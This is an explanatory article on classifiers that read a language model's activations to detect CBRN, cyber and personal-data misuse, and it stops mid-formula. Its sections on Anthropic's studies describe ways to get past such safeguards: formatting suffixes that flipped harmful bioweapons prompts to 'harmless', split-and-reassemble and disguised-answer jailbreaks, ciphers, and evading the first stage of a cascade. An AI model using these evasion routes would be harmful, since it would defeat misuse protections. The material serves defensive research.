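# Deployed classifiers that read a model's internals: biosecurity, cyber misuse and personal data

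## How a classifier can read a model's internal activations

Companies that offer large language models to the public screen the traffic for misuse, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. They commonly use a text classifier, a second language model that classifies the text of a conversation. Some companies also use a far smaller classifier that takes as input the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. This method comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. The publicly reported cases are Anthropic's filter for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the cyber misuse monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a personal-data filter that the interpretability company Goodfire built with the Japanese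 technology company Rakuten.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries, and a 200-token prompt produces 200 activations at every layer. A token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the word "culture" gets a different vector in a prompt about opera than in one about growing bacteria.

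People can often interpret combinations of entries, though rarely a single entry. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the "linear representation hypothesis" that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If one direction corresponds to talk of dangerous pathogens, for example, a classifier needs only a weighted sum of an activation's entries to measure how far it points in that direction.

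A linear probe is a classifier that computes this weighted sum:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and constant −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, adding the constant gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. To find good weights, engineers run labelled examples through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. This training doesn't change the language model. Once deployed, the probe flags anything that scores above a threshold the engineers choose.

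This gives one score per token, while an operator usually wants one per prompt. The simplest remedy is mean pooling, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as their most basic design. It averages the weighted sums over all n tokens before the constant and the sigmoid come in:

p = σ((1/n) Σ w · h_j + b)

Mean pooling works poorly on long inputs that contain only a short dangerous passage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes such a passage as a signal drowned by noise. As an invented example, suppose 20 tokens carry a harmful request and have a value of 8 each before the sigmoid, while every other token has −2. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 2 and the score is 0.88. In a document of 10,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −1.98 and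 a score of 0.12, which most thresholds would let through.

Other ways of pooling take the highest score, the score at the last token, or a weighted average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling methods on Llama 3.3 70B at spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm. Probes that weighted or averaged all tokens did best, and learned weights did only slightly better than a simple mean. The last-token probe was consistently poor. This ranking may not hold for tasks where a few words in a long text determine the correct label.

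### Sparse autoencoders and SAE probes

A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,097 numbers, and a person who looks at them learns little about what makes the score rise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to put activations into a more legible form. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder computes feature i as

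f_i(h) = ReLU(W_i · h + b_i)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The arithmetic for a single feature is thus close to that of a linear probe, except that nobody supplies labels. The weights come from training on ordinary text with two penalties, one for errors in the rebuilt activation and one for feature activity. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token.

Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One was strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly active on mentions of similar bridges and other landmarks. About 65% of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

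An SAE probe is a classifier that takes the features as input. As Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains, a plain probe predicts directly from h, whereas an SAE probe first computes z = encoder(h) and then predicts from z. Because only a few features are likely to matter for a given concept, some researchers select a subset before training the probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) kept the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples, for instance the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe) to those.

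The encoder works from h alone, so z cannot contain anything about the text that h lacks, and it normally contains less. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a classifier on the features has no access to the rest. An SAE probe can therefore outperform a probe on h only in indirect ways. Its features may make the right pattern easier to learn when labelled examples are few or differ from the real traffic, though researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. A person can also look up which features drive a decision.

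### What a probe costs

The model already computes its activations to answer the user, so a probe on them adds only the weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's CBRN system, estimates how much computation this saves over a separate classifier, using Google's open Gemma 3 models. It counts 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation in the 27-billion-parameter version. With one multiplication and one addition per entry, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

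Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a text classifier about as capable as the model itself could double the cost of the service. In the earlier study of re-used representations, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost. For a probe they assumed 0.1%, a figure they call illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. An SAE encoder needs more computation than a linear probe. For an SAE of the size Goodfire used, with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder takes roughly 270 million operations per token, still under 2% of what the model itself needs.

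Some operators cannot probe the main model, for example because they rent it from another company and receive only its text. They can instead run a sidecar, a small model that processes the same text in parallel, and probe its activations. The sidecar needs a full pass of its own, which for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token, the same as for a text classifier of that size. It still saves some computation over the text classifier because it does not have to write out a verdict, and Goodfire points out that once it is running, further probes for other kinds of content add almost no computation. The sidecar's activations reflect how the sidecar itself represents the text and carry no direct information about the state of the main model.

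### Three baselines

Studies of probes usually compare them with some or all of three alternatives. The easiest to set up is a prompted language model, which is given instructions in plain words and needs no training for the task. Kramár and colleagues added the user's text to a fixed detection prompt and took the classification from the model's reply. McKenzie and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, one labelling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, because the models often refused to discuss the examples.

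Engineers make a fine-tuned text classifier by adjusting a language model's weights on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues made theirs by replacing the final layer of Llama and Gemma models with a classification layer and training the whole network on the same synthetic data as the probes. The third baseline is a plain probe on raw activations. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues called this a strong baseline for classifiers built on SAE features in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*.

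How much a probe's results show depends on what it is compared with. A probe may beat a prompted model only because it had labelled examples to learn from. Beating a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples is better evidence that activations are worth using, though the classifier's size also matters. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues outperformed models with one billion parameters but generally trailed the largest prompted ones. Because probes need less compute, equal performance can be reason enough to choose one. If a probe uses SAE features, neither comparison shows that the features helped, since a plain probe on the same activations might have done just as well. To show that, the SAE probe has to beat a plain probe trained on the same data and tuned with equal care.

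### Counting errors when misuse is rare

Recall is the share of target cases that a classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of flags that are right. The four can look very different for the same classifier. Take a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%:

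| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 999,490 | 999,990 |
| Total | 509 | 999,491 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9 out of 509, or just under 2%. The flag rate is 0.051%, almost the same as the false positive rate, and it would have been 0.050% if the classifier had missed all ten harmful exchanges. A company that publishes a low flag rate therefore shows that its classifier rarely bothers ordinary users, but not how much misuse it catches.

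In general, if a fraction π of the traffic is harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

With π this small, better recall barely improves precision. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example from 1.8% to 2.0%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and one or two intrusions. With a hundred false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson wrote that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

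Research papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random target case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how rare the target is, so a classifier can have a good AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that work from logs of an AI agent's tool use. One with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Misuse of a public chatbot is probably much rarer than that.

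McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. On a million harmless exchanges, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms, far too many if each one stops a user. That rate is tolerable in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only some cases to one that needs more, because a false alarm at the first step then only adds some computation. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and forwards 5% of traffic to a classifier that uses 25% as much, the total is 1.35% of the main model's compute. However, the cascade misses any harmful exchange that the probe scores as safe, because that exchange never reaches the better classifier.

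### From offline test to live blocking

How far a company has deployed the classifier determines which of these numbers it can measure. In an offline test, engineers run the classifier on examples they have collected and labelled beforehand, so they can compute recall and the false positive rate. But real traffic may differ from the examples. This difference, called distribution shift, can make a classifier perform much worse in deployment than in the test.

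Shadow deployment means running the classifier on real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. This measures how often the classifier flags real traffic, but not its recall, because nobody has labelled the harmful exchanges it missed. It also reveals little about how attackers would adapt, since they can't tell when they have been flagged.

In live monitoring, the conversation continues after a flag. The flagged exchange may go to a stronger classifier or to human reviewers, and the company may later restrict the account. In live blocking, a flag makes the system refuse the request or cut off the answer. A company can use both. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was using probes to flag potential cyber misuse of Claude in real time and was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. The classifier in the table above would flag 500 harmless exchanges,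 which would need further review under live monitoring and would be refused under live blocking. Stopping a harmful answer partway would also require the system to update the score as the model produces each token.

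## Anthropic's research tests on bioweapons prompts, 2024 and 2025

Two studies by Anthropic researchers preceded the company's deployed CBRN classifier. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues tested whether SAE features are better inputs for a bioweapons classifier than raw activations. In June 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and a partly retrained model with separate text classifiers. Both teams ran their classifiers offline on prompts they had generated or collected, so they could not measure how often the classifiers would flag ordinary users.

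### Features against raw activations

The 2024 study is a short preliminary note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. Bricken and colleagues compare their results to what someone might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting. They were interested in classifiers as an extra layer of defence. A classifier may fail on different prompts than a model's refusal training does. If so, an attacker would have to get past both.

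An SAE can help with this task only if some of its features correspond to dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that even the team's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, contained few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making bombs, recreational drugs and other dangerous or illegal items. After the team added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data, the feature that best predicted harmful prompts was active on passages about modifying pathogens.

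In their main comparisons, Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose training data included extra unlabelled biology text. This gave the feature classifiers an advantage unrelated to sparsity, since probes on raw activations do not use the SAE and could not benefit from that text.

The researchers ran the comparison on two language models: a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they used an SAE with one million features. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to middle-layer activations from synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They tested the classifiers on several other synthetic datasets and on a dataset they called "human".

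To get one list of inputs for a whole prompt, Bricken and colleagues tried two methods. The last-token method uses only the activation, or the features, at the end of the prompt. Max-pooling takes the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt:

z_i = max_j f_i(h_j)

where f_i(h_j) is the value of feature i at token j. Since most features are zero on most tokens, the maximum roughly records whether a concept came up at all. The researchers applied the same operation to each entry of the raw activations, where a high value is harder to interpret.

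On the 18-layer model, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic datasets, or perhaps slightly better. On Claude 3 Sonnet, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic datasets, but raw activations did slightly better on the human dataset. The choice of pooling had a clearer effect. For both features and raw activations, max-pooling did much better than using the last token on the synthetic datasets but worse on the human dataset.

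Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the order reversed on the human dataset. Max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, so the classifier may have learned quirks of the synthetic prompts that human-written prompts don't share. If so, the result is discouraging for features, because their small advantage appeared on generated text and disappeared on the data that probably most resembled real use. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also found that max-pooled features outperformed raw activations, though raw activations have done better in other comparisons.

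The feature classifier did better when its training prompts included the markers used in chat models' training text to show whether the human or the assistant is speaking. Bricken and colleagues advise using these markers consistently for the language model, the SAE and the classifier. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved results on every dataset except the human one.

The most favourable result for features came from prompts in unfamiliar formats. The researchers converted one of the synthetic datasets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into text encodings such as base64. On this dataset, the feature classifier had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. This means that, given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the feature classifier scored the harmful prompt higher about 96% of the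 time, and the raw-activation classifier did so about 90% of the time.

The gap was smaller on the same prompts in their original form. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, a student asks about the after-effects of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labelled the question differently in standard English and in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless. These results suggest that features can help when the format of a prompt changes, but they come from one converted dataset and an SAE trained on data that was 90% biology. An AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless prompts, so the gap at a threshold suitable for live use could be larger or smaller.

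### A shortcut in the training data

Each of the classifier's weights belonged to a feature, so the researchers could look up the examples on which the most important features were active. One feature with a large negative weight was active on text that specified academic formatting, such as length and layout. It lowered the harm score of requests that mentioned such formatting, although this has little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

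This came from the training data. The feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its data, but an attacker could easily break that pattern by asking for something dangerous in an academic style.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by writing three short endings that strongly activated the formatting feature and attaching each one to 300 harmful prompts, which made 900 altered prompts. The classifiers had already been trained on the 300 original prompts, labeled "harmful". Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier gave the original prompts high harm scores but scored almost all of the altered ones as harmless.

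The endings also caused the raw-activation classifier to miss harmful prompts, even though it didn't use the formatting feature. Both classifiers had learned the same shortcut from the same data, but only the features revealed it. To test whether raw activations could have revealed it too, the researchers found the prompts that most strongly activated the entries with the largest weights, then built a second set of endings from common phrases in those prompts. These endings, mostly polite closing remarks, worked far less well, and both classifiers still scored the vast majority of the prompts as harmful.

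This is good evidence that features can help engineers debug a classifier, even one that doesn't use features itself. It is weaker evidence of how often they would help, because it rests on one shortcut and on endings that the researchers chose by hand. Someone who reads the training prompts, or asks a language model to read them, might also notice the pattern. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAE features with a language model at finding artificial correlations that researchers had planted in collections of text. The features revealed the correlations, but the language model, which read the texts in batches and listed up to ten correlations per batch, found them only inconsistently.

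When Bricken and colleagues set the formatting feature to zero and retrained the classifier, its results got worse on several synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on the human one. One would expect this if the test data contained the same formatting pattern as the training data, because a classifier could then score higher by using that pattern as a shortcut. An engineer who looked only at these test scores would have kept the feature.

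Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with classifiers for malicious prompts such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions to AI agents. The data came from 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. In such a collection, any feature that reveals which dataset a prompt came from also reveals its label. Fomin retrained the classifier with one dataset left out at a time and computed, for each feature j,

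r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

where w_j is the feature's normal weight and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is absent. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.1 without one of the datasets, r_j is at most 0.05, and the feature was probably useful only for recognising that dataset.

Fomin counted features with r_j below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 44% in Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share from 14% to 56%. Removing all 14 Llama features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information. Engineers can thus use readable features to find a flaw in the data, but they probably have to repair the data itself, for instance by adding harmful requests in an academic style.

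### Decision trees and the part the SAE leaves out

Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions are easy to understand when the inputs are features. In a simplified tree with two levels, the first question was whether a feature for dangerous pathogens was active. The other two features concerned the airborne spread of a substance and the survival of a pathogen. All the thresholds were close to zero, so each question amounted to whether the concept had come up.

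A person can follow such a tree from start to finish, which is hardly possible with a logistic regression over thousands of features. But the trees were less accurate, even with five levels, the depth that did best in validation. Trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations. This is unsurprising, because each split in a tree uses only one entry, and a single entry of a raw activation rarely corresponds to one concept.

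Another experiment concerned the information that an SAE loses. If ĥ is the activation that the decoder rebuilds from the features, the residual is

r = h − ĥ

The researchers trained another classifier on the residual and added its output to the feature classifier's inputs. This closed the gap in a Claude 3 Sonnet test where a classifier using only features had done worse than one using raw activations, but part of the score then came from a vector that people can't interpret.

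A classifier trained only on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as one trained on the features or on the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that the cause may be the SAE's training penalty on feature activity, which makes the SAE underestimate how strong each feature is. If a concept has a true strength of 5 and the SAE records 4, the remaining 1 stays in the residual, where a classifier can still detect it. A good score for a feature classifier therefore does not show that the SAE has isolated the relevant information, since much of the same information may also remain in the residual.

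Bricken and colleagues concluded that features added considerable complexity and that raw activations may be preferable where accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of features.

### Re-using the guarded model's computation

Cunningham and colleagues left SAEs out of the 2025 study and focused on reducing the computation a classifier needs. Anthropic had already shown that a separate text classifier could make a model harder to jailbreak. The researchers now tested how much of that protection remained if the classifier reused work the guarded model was already doing. They studied only users' prompts, not the model's answers, because a prompt classifier and the guarded model process the same text and can share computation, and because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes.

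The training data consisted of about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts from a "constitution", a document listing permitted and restricted kinds of content. The researchers then translated the prompts, encoded them in ciphers or inserted them into jailbreak templates.

The researchers needed to test whether the classifiers could handle attacks they had not been trained on. They made about 4,000 harmful test prompts by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions, partly with methods absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier Anthropic classifier system and obtained an answer that one of its classifiers labeled harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many requests that sound dangerous but aren't, so the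 study's false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe. The mean probe averages over all tokens and has trouble with short harmful passages in long texts. The moving-average probe uses the same training method but combines the tokens differently when it classifies a prompt. It first computes a score for each token, s_t = σ(w · h_t), and then updates a running average:

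EMA_t = α s_t + (1 − α) EMA_(t−1)

The exponential moving average (EMA) starts at EMA_0 = 0. α was 0.5, so the latest token counts for half of the average, the one before it for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. The score for the whole prompt is the highest value the average reaches.

In the earlier invented example, 20 harmful tokens had a value of 8 before the sigmoid and all other tokens had −2. The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.9997 and 0.12. The running average stays near 0.12 during the harmless text. The first harmful token raises it to 0.56 and the second to 0.78, and after seven it is above 0.99. The result is the same whether the document has 50 tokens or 10,000, while the mean probe's score fell from 0.88 to 0.12 between those two lengths.

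The averaging also gives some protection against false alarms. If a single harmless token has a value of 8, the average rises to 0.56 and then falls to 0.34 and 0.23, never crossing a threshold of 0.7. Two such tokens in a row would cross it, which is more likely to happen in a long document. Kramár and colleagues later found this weakness in tests on cyber misuse. A moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for a mean probe, although it missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 99% for the mean probe. Cunningham and colleagues kept the moving average for live use in Anthropic's later CBRN system because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

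For the suffix probe, the researchers appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and applied the probe only to the activation at the question's last token. This activation can draw on all the preceding text, and the question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information there. The probe also always reads the same position in the same sentence. However, the guarded model has to process the added text, which takes more computation and may delay the start of its answer.

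Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI also studied the effect of such added text. They found on a version of GPT-4o that describing the task to the model improved probes most when labelled examples were few or the test data differed from the training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared appended texts on three open models, always testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on average. An instruction to sort it into classes labelled A and B raised it by 3.6 points, and an irrelevant fact about the ocean made almost no difference. Asking the model to classify seems to matter more than how the categories are worded, although naming the real categories did help at a strict false positive rate of 1%. The gain was small on a Qwen model, whose probe was already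 close to the maximum.

### Retraining a single layer

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a method between a probe and a full text classifier. They copied the guarded model's final layer and trained the copy to answer the appended question with a verdict of harmful or not harmful. The classifier shares all earlier layers with the guarded model, so it adds little computation beyond processing the appended question and running one extra layer. The original final layer still produces normal answers. Training the whole model to classify its own prompts could have affected its other abilities and would have made the classifier harder to update.

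Cunningham and colleagues repeated the experiment, retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, and found no clear improvement over retraining one. All versions did slightly worse than a fully retrained classifier. On prompts like those in training, the partly retrained models had much higher error than fully retrained classifiers with similar test scores. The researchers attribute the better-than-expected test results to the size of the underlying model, which appears to help a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts.

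### How the methods ranked

The ordinary AUROC gives little weight to the low false positive rates that a live classifier needs, because rates below 1% occupy only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis and measured the area between 0.1% and 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Dividing this area by the width of the axis gives the average recall over that range. A classifier whose recall rises in a straight line from 30% to 90% on this logarithmic axis would score 60%.

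Anthropic's researchers compared the methods with text classifiers of four sizes from the same model family, which needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the guarded model. All were trained on the same kind of data.

| Method | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% text classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
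| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% text classifier, or slightly better |

The mean and moving-average probes differ only in how they combine tokens at the time of classification. Switching from the mean to the moving average raised the probe's performance from below that of the smallest text classifier to above that of the second smallest. The guarded model's activations therefore contained much more usable information than the mean probe's results suggested. The suffix probe did about as well as the moving-average probe but was assumed to need roughly thirty times as much compute, so it is hard to justify on these results.

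The text classifiers used for comparison may have been weaker than they could have been. Cunningham and colleagues note that the small models had been trained on amounts of text proportional to their size, and that a company could train them for longer or on a larger model's outputs, either of which might narrow the gap.

The researchers also tested cascades in which a fully retrained version of the largest model, the classifier that needed the most computation, examined only the prompts that a first stage passed on. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on every prompt, with no significant loss of performance. When computation was tightly limited, the probe did better. The second stage needs about as much computation as the guarded model itself. If the whole cascade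 is limited to 5% of that amount, a probe that uses 0.1% can pass on 4.9% of harmless prompts, while a retrained layer that uses 4.25% can pass on only 0.75%.

Some cascades did slightly better than the compute-intensive second classifier alone. The two stages tended to make different mistakes, and a lenient first stage filtered out many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, while losing few of the harmful ones it would have caught.

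### Undisclosed costs and untested attacks

Anthropic did not disclose how much compute the probes and the retrained layer actually use, so the figures above are only illustrative. The ranking by performance does not depend on them, but the comparison of cascades on a fixed compute budget does. If the retrained layer used somewhat less compute than assumed, it could take the probe's place.

A more serious limitation is that nobody had tried to defeat these classifiers. The attackers in the test data had targeted Claude 3.5 models with other safeguards, whereas the probes used a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They neither knew about the probes nor received feedback from them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model that the attacker is manipulating. A prompt that changes how the model represents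 a request may also change the probe's score, while a separate text classifier has its own representation.

Cascades give attackers another weakness to exploit, since they only have to evade the probe. Such attacks might erase the gains that cascades showed on a fixed set of prompts. The 900 altered prompts in the 2024 study show how simple evasion can be when a classifier has learned a shortcut, although those researchers could inspect the classifier and an outside attacker could not. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that testing against adaptive attackers would be necessary before real-world use, and Anthropic later paid outside testers to attack its CBRN system directly.

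## Anthropic's production system for CBRN content

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first CBRN filter, a pair of text classifiers that did not use activations. One checked users' prompts and the other checked the model's answers. In January 2026, the company published a successor in which a linear probe scores every exchange and a text classifier examines only those that score high. The researchers built and tested two other systems in between, which makes it easier to see what each change contributed.

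### The text classifiers of 2025

Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers on synthetic prompts and answers generated from a constitution that allows, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless queries written by a contractor. Anthropic's researchers also generated synthetic prompts and answers from a constitution for their later study of probes, in June 2025.

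Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works across a whole domain, and nobody found one that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation.

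The researchers then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate on real traffic. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to only 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and it was not statistically significant.

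In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on at least one question, four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their answers with an automated grader, and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so attacks were easier than they would be against a live service. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company began using classifiers of this type to block CBRN content in real time in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 was the first model they guarded.

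### Classifying the answer together with the question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing revealed two ways around the pair of classifiers. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble them, or could have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier did not have access to the question, so it sometimes could not recognise what the answer was about.

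These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but under two of the attacks it answered only 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who evades the classifiers this way therefore gets worse advice, though the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

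The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which classifies the answer in the context of the prompt. It first assesses the prompt alone, then updates its assessment with each batch of tokens the model writes. The existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked on whole exchanges, so the researchers needed no new training method. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because the old output classifier had been a smaller model.

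Anthropic paid people to attack both the exchange classifier and a rebuilt version of the older pair. Attackers had to find one strategy that worked on eight CBRN questions. Language models graded the answers for detail, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older pair and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

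### Why a cascade of text classifiers still costs too much

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first stage used an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and sent about 10% of traffic to the second, which they fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at a rate of five in 569,000 queries, the same as with the single exchange classifier.

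The cost of a cascade, relative to running its second stage on everything, is roughly

relative cost = c + e

where c is the cost of the first stage as a share of the second's, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Here this gives 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the total. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, since the cost could never fall below 0.33. Any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

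Overall, the cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Part of this saving came from the new Haiku 4.5 classifier, which alone needed a third as much computation as its predecessor. Multiplying this saving by the one from using two stages gives 0.43/3, or about 0.14, which would be a sevenfold reduction. The paper does not explain why the reported reduction is smaller, but the difference may come from rounding or from software improvements that helped one stage more than the other.

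### Training a probe to score an unfinished answer

The probe that replaced the first stage uses the activations from every layer of the guarded model, joined into one long list. In Gemma 3 27B, this list would have about 188,000 entries per token. For each token t, the probe computes a value from the list h_t:

z_t = w · h_t + b

Such a probe has to score every token while the model is still writing, but the training data has only one label for each whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues got these labels from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and made two changes to the usual training method.

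The first change is to average the values over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers used a window of M = 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a value of 8 and the 15 before it have −2. That token would score 0.9997 on its own, but the window average is −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. Four such tokens in the window would push the average above zero. A single token like this therefore cannot make a harmless exchange look harmful. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which the researchers did not try in training.

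The second change adjusts how much each token's error counts. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless question about laboratory equipment, but only one later turns to something dangerous and is labeled "harmful". If all tokens count equally, the shared opening is treated as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe then minimizes its error by scoring the opening at 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. In live use, many ordinary conversations would start close to the threshold.

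To avoid this, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σ_t a_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t))

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

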